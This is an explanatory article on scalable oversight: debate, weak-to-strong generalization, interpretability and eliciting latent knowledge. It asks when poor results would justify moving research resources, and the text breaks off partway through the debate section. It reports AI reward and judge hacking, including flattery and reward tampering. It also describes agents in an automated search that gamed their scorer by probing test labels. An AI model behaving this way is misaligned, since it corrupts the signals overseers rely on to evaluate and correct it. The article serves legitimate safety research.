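# When Debate and Weak-to-Strong Results Would Justify Moving Resources to Interpretability or Latent-Knowledge Research

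## What is being decided, and between which kinds of research?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research that aims to help a weaker supervisor, such as a person, accurately judge a stronger AI system and give it accurate training signals. Two of its main methods are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Other researchers address the same problem by studying models' internal computations (interpretability) or by looking for ways to make a model report what it knows when nobody can check the report (eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK).

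All of this work draws on a limited supply of researchers, computing time and grants. If experiments showed that debate and weak-to-strong training fail, some of their resources could go to interpretability or ELK instead. Whether they should depends on what failed and on whether the alternatives would do better.

### Where human feedback stops working

Developers steer today's language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's responses. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, a step called reward modelling, then strengthen the behaviour it scores highly and weaken the rest. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) calls RLHF very effective as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. In the paper's example, the method breaks down when a model writes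 a million lines of extremely complicated code, because no person could reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one will still give a rating, and the model will still be trained on that rating. The model may then learn to win approval by exploiting the rater's errors rather than by answering correctly, which is called judge hacking. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), cites work by Denison and colleagues in which language models went from simple exploits of inaccurate training signals, such as flattery, to tampering with their own reward, so bad feedback on easy tasks can cause harm on other tasks.

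Debate tries to help a weak supervisor judge better, while weak-to-strong training accepts the supervisor's poor judgments and tries to train a good model from them. Burns and colleagues use "scalable oversight" only for methods that improve the supervision itself, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also applies the term to weak-to-strong training. The broader definition suits a decision about resources, because both methods depend on how well a weak supervisor can judge a model's outputs.

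### Debate, and how to score a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and attack each other's case. A less capable judge then picks a winner. People can act on the verdict directly, or developers can use it as a training reward for the debaters. In another version, one model proposes an answer and a critic responds to it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses this version to label rewards. The judge sees the problem, the stronger model's proposed answer and the critic's argument.

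Debate assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. Its proponents hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Kenton and colleagues note that theorists have connected debate with interactive proofs from complexity theory and have shown that a very limited judge can in principle supervise quite complex tasks. They add that these guarantees hold only once the debaters' training against the judge has converged.

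That leaves a good deal for a developer to establish. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- training has taught the systems to play the game well;
- the game rewards correctness when they do play it well;
- the systems will behave similarly once deployed;
- for safety, it is enough that they answer correctly most of the time.

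Debate depends on the claim that good play is rewarded because it is correct, and that claim is far from certain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, describes judge hacking as the default outcome with current models and protocols unless developers add restrictions on the players.

Researchers usually measure debate by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. They can calculate it only for questions whose answers they already know. Kenton and colleagues turned existing test sets into questions with one right and one wrong option, so a judge who guesses scores about 50%. To interpret a higher score, researchers commonly compare it with two baselines.

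In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent replies. Kenton and colleagues ran the consultant twice on each question, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which human raters cannot tell the two apart. A judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%, so the researchers think consultancy is probably a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person sees one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

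The other baseline is the judge answering without help from a stronger model, and this comparison matters more for oversight. Suppose a judge scores 70% alone, 58% after consultancy and 66% after debate. Debate beats consultancy by eight points, but the judge is still four points more accurate alone.

The kind of task also affects what a debate result shows. In many debate experiments, the debaters can read an article and the judge sees only the quotations they pick from it. A judge working alone lacks so much information that an accurate quotation can help a great deal. A gain in that setting is evidence that debate can convey information to a judge, but weaker evidence that it can make up for a judge's poorer reasoning. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to surpass people in reasoning as well as in knowledge of facts.

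### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues replace the human supervisor with a small model to study the problem before superhuman systems exist. They train the small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They train a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. That copy's score, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of what the strong model can do when its training labels have no errors. The useful product is the student, which the experimenters hope will outperform its teacher.

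They measure success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 66% and the strong ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.30. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that falls below its teacher gets a negative number. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 60.6% and 62% also give 0.30, although the student has gained only 0.6 points. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for work that people cannot evaluate, so researchers can measure PGR only on stand-ins for the tasks they are worried about.

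The method depends on the strong model already having a good internal grasp of the task from pretraining. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, rather than teach the task. But the strong model could instead learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be a bigger danger later, because future models will probably understand human errors much better than the strong models in their experiments understood a small model's mistakes.

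### Looking inside, and asking what the model knows

Debate and weak-to-strong training are black-box methods in their standard forms, since the supervisor works only with a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability-based oversight adds white-box evidence, taken from the model's internal states. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to get it. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts, proposes what each part does and tests those proposals. Concept-based work starts from a concept people already have, such as a statement being false, and searches for something in the network that corresponds to it. This work commonly uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers computed inside it as it runs) and returns a score for the concept. Either approach could give a supervisor a warning or an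 explanation to compare with the model's output.

The assumption this time is that the property the supervisor cares about exists inside the network in a form a tool can find, and that the tool has found the property itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. Neither part can be taken for granted. As Sharkey and colleagues point out in their review, probes detect correlations. Networks also do not always work in terms people would think of. The review mentions a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. It concludes that the field is still a long way from most of its goals, including monitoring for dangerous behaviour.

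ELK is a problem for which people have proposed both black-box and white-box solutions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced it with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by searching for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to a human. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage, the model must in some sense have registered the tampering. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model has and uses but does not report.

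To find out what the model knows, the ARC report considers adding a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions using the model's internal computation, and training it on simple cases where people are sure of the truth. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The direct translator puts what the model has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. They agree on every case that people can check and differ in the cases where the supervisor needs help. Adding cameras would not solve this problem, because a supervisor can have all the data and still lack the knowledge to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose laser-scanner readings go straight to an operator who cannot interpret them.

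Friedl and colleagues define ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system which honestly reports its beliefs. The strategy can use whatever feedback people are able to give, but the model should also answer honestly when people could not have checked the answer. Work on ELK assumes that the model has something like beliefs, and that these can be put into human concepts. The second assumption requires a mapping between the AI's model of the world and a person's, which ARC considers the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The theorem does not establish how often such training would succeed. It also does not cover strategies that examine the model's internals, which is one reason why work on ELK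 and interpretability overlaps so much.

These fields use different standards of proof. A debate experiment reports an average over many questions. When ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called eliciting latent knowledge unsolved in the worst case, it meant that for every strategy ARC had thought of, its researchers could describe a situation in which the trained model would answer badly despite knowing better. Debate would also fail that test today, so a fair comparison has to hold both fields to the same standard.

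### The choice at the margin

The decision is whether the next researcher hired, the next block of computing time or the next round of grants should go to interpretability or ELK instead of debate and weak-to-strong work. Favouring a shift of that size doesn't require thinking debate is worthless, and someone who thinks debate is unlikely to work can still oppose the shift if they expect the resources to achieve even less elsewhere.

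The starting point is lopsided. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated the full-time staff behind each line of work:

| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's activations into features with recognisable meanings) | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
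| Debate | no figure |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so these figures are guesses with wide margins of error. Even so, if everyone working on weak-to-strong training moved to reverse engineering, that field would grow by at most a fifth, whereas moving them to latent knowledge could as much as double the work there.

The decision also covers grants. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, total funding for its Alignment Project has reached £27 million. Many of the alignment questions in the project's research agenda concern scalable oversight and debate, but UK AISI attributes this largely to what its own teams and collaborators had worked on and asks readers not to treat it as a ranking. Training through debate also takes more compute than the baseline it replaces, partly because it needs more steps to reach its best accuracy.

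The categories also overlap. Burns and colleagues present their set-up as a general way to study problems like ELK, since weak-to-strong training is an attempt to draw out what a strong model already knows. Moving resources from one category to the other would therefore sometimes change a project's label more than its content.

Before a bad result can justify moving resources, someone has to decide whether the method's premise failed or only one implementation of it. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level. With the simplest training method, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and the strong ceiling on language tasks. With an extra term in the training objective that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Anyone who had abandoned the method because of the lower figure would have mistaken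 a failure of the implementation for a failure of the premise. If the premise were wrong, the student would still repeat its teacher's mistakes after competent people had tried other objectives, better labels and stronger students, even though a high strong ceiling showed that it had the ability. A low ceiling would not show that the premise was wrong, because the model might have had no knowledge to draw out. Similarly, a probe that misses lies because its designers chose poor training examples needs better examples, and it counts against interpretability only if careful repairs keep failing.

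## How poor must weak-to-strong results be to count as failure?

The first weak-to-strong experiments went fairly well on ordinary language tasks and badly on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. The poor reward-modelling results could mean that weak labels can't draw out a strong model's knowledge, or only that nobody had yet found the right way to train on them. Later work has made the second explanation more likely without ruling out the first.

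### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models that had been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

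| Task | PGR with the simplest training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confident predictions: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
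| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations: up by 0.1 to 0.2 |

The reward-modelling result matters most for oversight, because a reward model that inherits its supervisor's mistakes will pass them on to the assistant. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and did not use those models to train an assistant. Even a high PGR would therefore not have shown whether a reward model stays accurate once an assistant is learning to maximise its score.

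The extra training in the last row is called generative fine-tuning. Before the student saw any weak labels, it learned to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad responses, without being told which ones people preferred. This was meant to make the distinction between better and worse responses more prominent inside the model, so that the student could learn it more easily from weak labels. The researchers gave the strong ceiling model the same training to keep the comparison fair, and PGR still rose. They caution that some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

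They also tried stopping training when the student's accuracy peaked. Combined with generative fine-tuning, this brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, about as good as some of the language and chess results. But they found the peak by checking the student against correct labels, which they call cheating, and they offer the figure only as an indication of what a better stopping rule might achieve.

The stopping point matters because a student trained on weak labels for too long can start to copy the teacher's errors. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to the same pattern in large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even between models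 of very different capacity. A low PGR may therefore mean only that the student saw too many weak labels.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training pushed all of them to match the labels. This is evidence against the worry about imitation, at least when the supervisor is a small model whose errors are hard to predict. If strong models were bound to copy weak supervisors, larger students should have agreed with the mistakes more often.

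### A search by hand

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, repeated the language experiments with public models. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many. The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets with a gap to measure. On four others, every model was close to perfect.

The team then tried to increase the gain. They twice had the student relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They tried three changes to the training objective. They also fitted probes to the strong model's activations and used them to make predictions directly, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the 10% of examples on which probe and teacher disagreed most. None of these methods helped consistently. The confidence term that had worked well for GPT-4 came closest, beating ordinary training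 on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This is consistent with the earlier result, since the term had also made little difference for models of this size in the GPT-4 family.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, part of the remaining gap was never recoverable. The strong ceiling comes from training on correct labels, which can teach a model something new as well as elicit what it already knew, so the ceiling may overstate how much there was to elicit. A PGR of 0.5 could then be close to the best possible score. The only way to find out is to look for a method that does better, and a small team can try only a few.

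### A search by machine

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much larger search, carried out partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

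They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. That price also affects how much human effort should go into this kind of work.

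The score needs some discounting, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents tune on the test set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept whichever model happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test items by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the teacher. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, a method chosen from a long series of scored attempts tends to look better than it is.

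Results on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the leading methods to checking mathematical answers and code, adjusting settings but not changing the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned baseline's score. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths.

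Low recovery doesn't show that weak labels can't elicit the knowledge, even when capable researchers have tried several methods. In the Qwen experiment, people had recovered only 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning. Five days later the same student, learning from the same teacher, had recovered 0.97, and only the training method had changed. The 0.23 was low because people had tried so few methods. The 2023 reward-modelling figure of about 0.1 came from a similarly short list of methods, so it may well have the same explanation, although nobody can assume that what worked on a 4-billion-parameter model would have worked on those models. A generous discount for overfitting doesn't change this conclusion much. Agents that started without separate directions soon converged on similar ideas, but they still reached nearly three times the human score.

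The result is weaker evidence about whether weak-to-strong training would work where it is needed, on tasks no person can judge. The agents could improve their methods only because a server with the correct labels kept scoring them, and no such server would exist for those tasks. Developers would have to find a method on tasks they can check and then trust it on the others. The drop from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on code shows how uncertain that step is. EleutherAI had similarly concluded from its own uneven results that even if a student generalises well, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

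The methods also overlap across research fields. One that scored 0.93 used contrast-consistent search, a technique for finding a model's representation of truth without labels, to help decide which weak labels to trust. Much of the improvement came from extracting the student's own answers and weighing them against the teacher's.

### The attempt on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

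Anthropic says this test used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it used one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, well short of 0.97. That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right from the teacher's confidence and the answer the untrained strong model leans towards. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process. If the technical post is right, nobody has reported trying the best method on a production model.

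On Sonnet 4, the strong model's preferences were too weak for the method to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues measured these preferences by asking the model to choose response A or B in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. They suspect that they failed to elicit the preferences properly and that the method has no fundamental limitation here. They had not tried letting the model reason before choosing, or scoring each response by the probability the model assigned to it.

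That explanation is plausible, and testing it would take little work compared with a new search. But someone could offer it after any negative result, since there is always another way of asking. Until somebody tries the alternatives, the Sonnet test is a reason to keep considering the pessimistic reading. It is the only one of these experiments run on a commercial model with the developer's own training systems, and it found no measurable benefit from a method that had looked strong on small models. The researchers observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on. Still, one method with one way of asking is a very small sample. The result was also a gain in points rather than a PGR, so it doesn't show how large a gap there was to recover.

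### Data the supervisor doesn't know

Weak-to-strong training would be of little use if it worked only on data resembling the examples the supervisor had mastered, because people overseeing a stronger system will face unfamiliar material. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to learn when to trust a weak teacher, describes confident errors in weak labels as growing catastrophically worse when the data changes. Two other groups have measured how much performance is lost.

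Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained teachers on one kind of data and had them label another. In a test with ordinary photographs and 19 types of corrupted image, such as blurred ones, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types. On three other image collections, in which the location, hospital or period changed, simple weak-to-strong training had an average PGR of 0.02, compared with about 0.6 on ordinary photographs without a shift.

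Their fix, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers. The student first learns from the examples on which all the teachers agree. Training then adjusts how much weight each teacher's labels receive. In most runs, the most accurate teacher ended up with the highest weight, even though there were no correct labels to identify it. On the three image collections, RAVEN raised PGR from 0.02 to 0.16 with three teachers and to 0.19 with five or seven. That is a large improvement, but it leaves more than four-fifths of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may come from what the ceiling model learned from correct labels for the new data, which the student could not have learned.

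RAVEN did much better with preferences. In one experiment, the teachers learned from judgments about helpfulness and then labelled examples about harmlessness. PGR was 0.22 with simple training and 0.59 with RAVEN. The shift apparently did little harm, since simple training scored 0.23 when the teachers had learned from harmlessness data. But the shifted experiment used three times as many training examples, which could have hidden a drop in PGR.

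RAVEN also depends on having at least one better teacher. In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in the random seed used to train them, and Jeon and colleagues say it is unclear whether these differences capture the variety among human annotators. If everyone supervising a system shares a blind spot, they will agree on the wrong label, and RAVEN's first stage will treat that label as safe.

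Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied a different shift, closer to the reward-modelling problem. They trained teacher and student on one preference dataset and tested the student on others covering the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differed in their prompts, response styles and the way people or models had judged the responses. The researchers used one pair of models from Meta's Llama series and one from Alibaba's Qwen series, and compared each student with a strong model trained on correct labels for the test dataset.

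With simple training, students fell 1.0 point short of that standard on the dataset they had learned from and 6.4 points short on the others. Strong models trained on correct labels from the original dataset also fell short on the others, by 5.2 points. Only about 1.2 points of the 6.4 therefore came from using weak labels, and the rest came from moving to a dataset with different standards. The paper presents the larger shortfall on the other datasets as a hidden weakness of weak-to-strong reward models, and its title and opening emphasise gains that fail to transfer.

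The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix support a more favourable reading than its title. They cover 24 combinations of model pair, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset. Simply trained students beat their teachers in 22 of these, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. Some of the margins are too small to mean much on their own. Summed over all 24 combinations, however, the students recovered about two-thirds of the gap between their teachers and strong models trained on correct labels from the same source. On the datasets they had learned from, they recovered a little over half.

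Le and colleagues' proposed repair, ANCHOR, penalises the student if its internal representations drift too far from those it had after pretraining. They reason that pretraining gave the model a broad understanding of what makes a response good, and that weak labels from one dataset can overwrite this understanding with that dataset's quirks. ANCHOR cut the average shortfall on unfamiliar data from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and the part of the shortfall caused by weak labels fell from 1.2 points to 0.2. Training took about 14% longer in a representative run.

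ANCHOR did not work in every case. A Qwen student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 2.6 points below its weak teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the weak teacher there, by 1.0 point. Most of the problem probably comes from what models learn from HelpSteer3, which better weak-to-strong training can't be expected to fix.

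### When the gap is too small

The Qwen results also show that PGR can be badly misleading when the gap between the weak teacher and the strong ceiling is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, the teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%, a difference of about one item in a test set of 1,222. A student that scored 89.20% therefore had a PGR of 15.4, because its gain over the teacher was about fifteen times that gap. The Qwen gap was smaller than one percentage point on four of the six datasets.

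Gaps of a more respectable size still produce a lot of noise. Suppose that a student gets 75% of 2,000 test items right and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 5 points. The standard error of its accuracy, which measures the typical error from having tested only a sample of items, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point.

Divided by the 5-point gap, this is about 0.2 in PGR. A 95% range would extend roughly 0.4 in each direction, so an observed PGR of 0.1 would be compatible with anything from a student that does worse than its teacher to one that recovers half the gap. The teacher and ceiling scores also have errors. Testing all three models on the same items cancels some of the error, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the others, but few papers account for this when reporting PGR.

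Reducing the standard error of the recovered fraction to 0.05 would take about 30,000 test items with a 5-point gap, but about 2,000 with a 20-point gap. Choosing models that are further apart is therefore usually a better way to measure recovery than collecting more data. Where the gap is small, researchers can add up the gains and the gaps over several datasets, then divide the total gain by the total gap. By this measure, the same simple training method on similar data appears to succeed in one model family and fail in another in the study by Le and colleagues. The Llama students recovered about 0.84 of the gap on the datasets they had learned from, while the Qwen students finished slightly below their teachers.

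### Would anyone supervise a superhuman system this way?

We might learn little about overseeing a superhuman system from even a precise and persistently low score on reward modelling. In the experiment, a student fails when it reproduces its teacher's preferences. If the teacher represents humanity, this is an odd definition of failure, because developers who train a system on human preferences generally want it to adopt them.

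People seem to have little reason to keep labelling things they don't understand, although the usual answer assumes that they will and that their labels will be wrong. Someone choosing between two plans they can't follow would know they were guessing. They would do better to tell the system in general terms what they want and rely on its ability to follow instructions. A small model is also not a good stand-in for a person who knows what they want but can't follow the details, because the model may have a poorer idea of what people like.

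This is a good reason to give the ChatGPT result less weight, but it doesn't eliminate weak supervision. People often don't realize they are guessing, so they don't know when to stop. The ability to follow general instructions also comes from training on tasks that people could evaluate, and a developer would still need to know whether it carries over to tasks that people can't evaluate. This is also a weak-to-strong question, but it has no convenient benchmark.

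Other differences make the experiments too easy. Future models may be better at imitating human mistakes, and Burns and colleagues point out that their models had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining. Human writing contains plenty of good answers to questions about science or sentiment, but it won't contain examples of superhuman judgment. The researchers did find that an image model pretrained without labels could greatly surpass a weaker teacher, which suggests that a student need not have seen the answers beforehand. They also proposed checking the set-up by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. An experiment with human supervisors would answer more of the objection than one with another pair of language models.

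### A test for failure

None of these studies specifies what result would show that weak-to-strong training can't work, so the criterion in the table is this reference's own. It applies to reward modelling or another task supervised by human judgment, and all five conditions would have to hold for the same kind of task. The 0.2 threshold is a judgment call. The 2023 reward-modelling results almost never exceeded it, while most of the hand-tuned methods in the automated study reached it.

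| Condition | What would meet it | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| Low across model families | PGR below 0.2 in at least three families, with a gap of 10 points or more and a standard error of 0.05 or less | Not met. Simple training did poorly in the GPT-4 family and on Qwen but well on Llama, where the gaps were small |
| Low under distribution shift | PGR below 0.2 on unfamiliar data, measured against a strong model trained on correct labels from the same source | Not met for reward models, where recovery was about two-thirds. Simple training on shifted images did very badly, by a more demanding standard |
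| No rise with scale | PGR flat or falling as the student grows, with the number of weak labels varied | Partly met by one model family in 2023; the number of labels remains untested there |
| Survives automated search | PGR still below 0.2 after agents have searched for better methods, tested on data they could not query | Contradicted on small models, where the search reached 0.97 |
| Appears at production scale | The same low score on a production model, with its strong ceiling measured | Unsettled. One method brought no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |

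Present evidence therefore falls well short of showing that the premise fails. The fourth condition best distinguishes a bad method from a bad premise, and it has the clearest result against failure. The fifth condition is the most relevant to real systems but has the least evidence.

One experiment could address both. Researchers would run the automated search directly on a production-scale model, where the agents could try different prompts for eliciting its judgments and different training methods. They would fix the budget and the final test datasets in advance, so that nobody could explain away a low score by proposing one more repair. The agents should have no access to the final test data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which applies similar agents to other problems, uses a separate evaluator that isolates its held-out data.

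Such a search would cost far more than $18,000, because each trial would require training a much larger model. If recovery still stayed below 0.2 across several datasets with wide gaps, the Sonnet result would no longer look like the product of a badly phrased question, and repeating it in two other model families would make a serious case for moving resources. If the agents found a method that worked at that scale and on tasks they had never seen, the low scores from 2023 would be only of historical interest.

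## Does debate help people and weaker models find the true answer?

Judges are usually more accurate after a debate between language models than after hearing a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate improves less reliably on the answers judges give unaided. The debaters in this section are ordinary language models that were prompted to debate, not trained to. Training models to win debates raises further problems, including arguments too tangled for a judge to check.

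The most encouraging early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. In that setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With a more capable consultant, however, judges agreed with it more often and got more answers wrong. Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Much of the early gain therefore seems to have come from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge.

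### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which the debaters had no text that was hidden from the participants. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants held a mistaken belief about the general topic, which made the false statement more tempting.

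In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The 16-point rise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final score is compatible with guessing. There were two options, so guessing would score 50% on average. The percentages imply about 92 people in this condition, which gives the final score a 95% range of roughly 48% to 68%. The group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and people who are mostly guessing tend to move back towards 50% on a second attempt, whatever they read in between.

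In two other conditions, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question in a group, so combining all three conditions gives a better estimate. Based on the counts that the percentages imply, about 324 people went from 48% correct to 59% (95% range about 53% to 64%). Debate probably helped by about ten points, but it left people not far above chance.

Judges who were more confident tended to be right more often. In the pooled debate and deliberation data, 61% of all final answers were correct, compared with 74% when people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined participants' answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. These votes use the same participants' answers, so they are not independent confirmation. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not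 improve accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one statement helped people judge a different statement about the same topic. Accuracy on the second statement was 58.4% after the debate, which was not significantly above chance. They take the similarity to the main result as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the study had too few participants to show that.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found firmer evidence that debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. The study recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim using reference sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across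 the same number of consultancy sessions.

The 6.9-point gain over the judges' own first answers matters most for oversight. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is partly due to consultants who misled judges. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge ended up right only 49% of the time. Sceptical judges gained about as much from debate as mainstream ones, but they also gained from consultancy, so debate's lead over consultancy among them was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

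### When the adviser is usually right

People usually ask a model they know to be mostly right, so a useful protocol has to work better than simply believing the model.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) revisits an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people chatted freely with a language model, without a debate, and answered difficult questions better than either people or the model could alone. This seemed to show that a simple conversation can make up for a supervisor's weakness.

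The transcripts suggest a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. A team can beat both of its members this way because the person fills gaps in the model's knowledge. The person doesn't have to find mistakes by examining the model's reasoning, and the team's advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

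This explains at most part of the original result. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more errors under any strategy. The pattern was also absent from the experiment's other task, which asked about stories too long for participants to finish in the time they had. Participants had little knowledge of their own to contribute to that task, so any gain there needs another explanation.

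Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics their participants knew little about: surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people chatted with a model that was right on 75% of the questions. The half who first read one argument for each answer, a very short form of debate, scored 73%, and the other half scored 69%. Neither group beat the model, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

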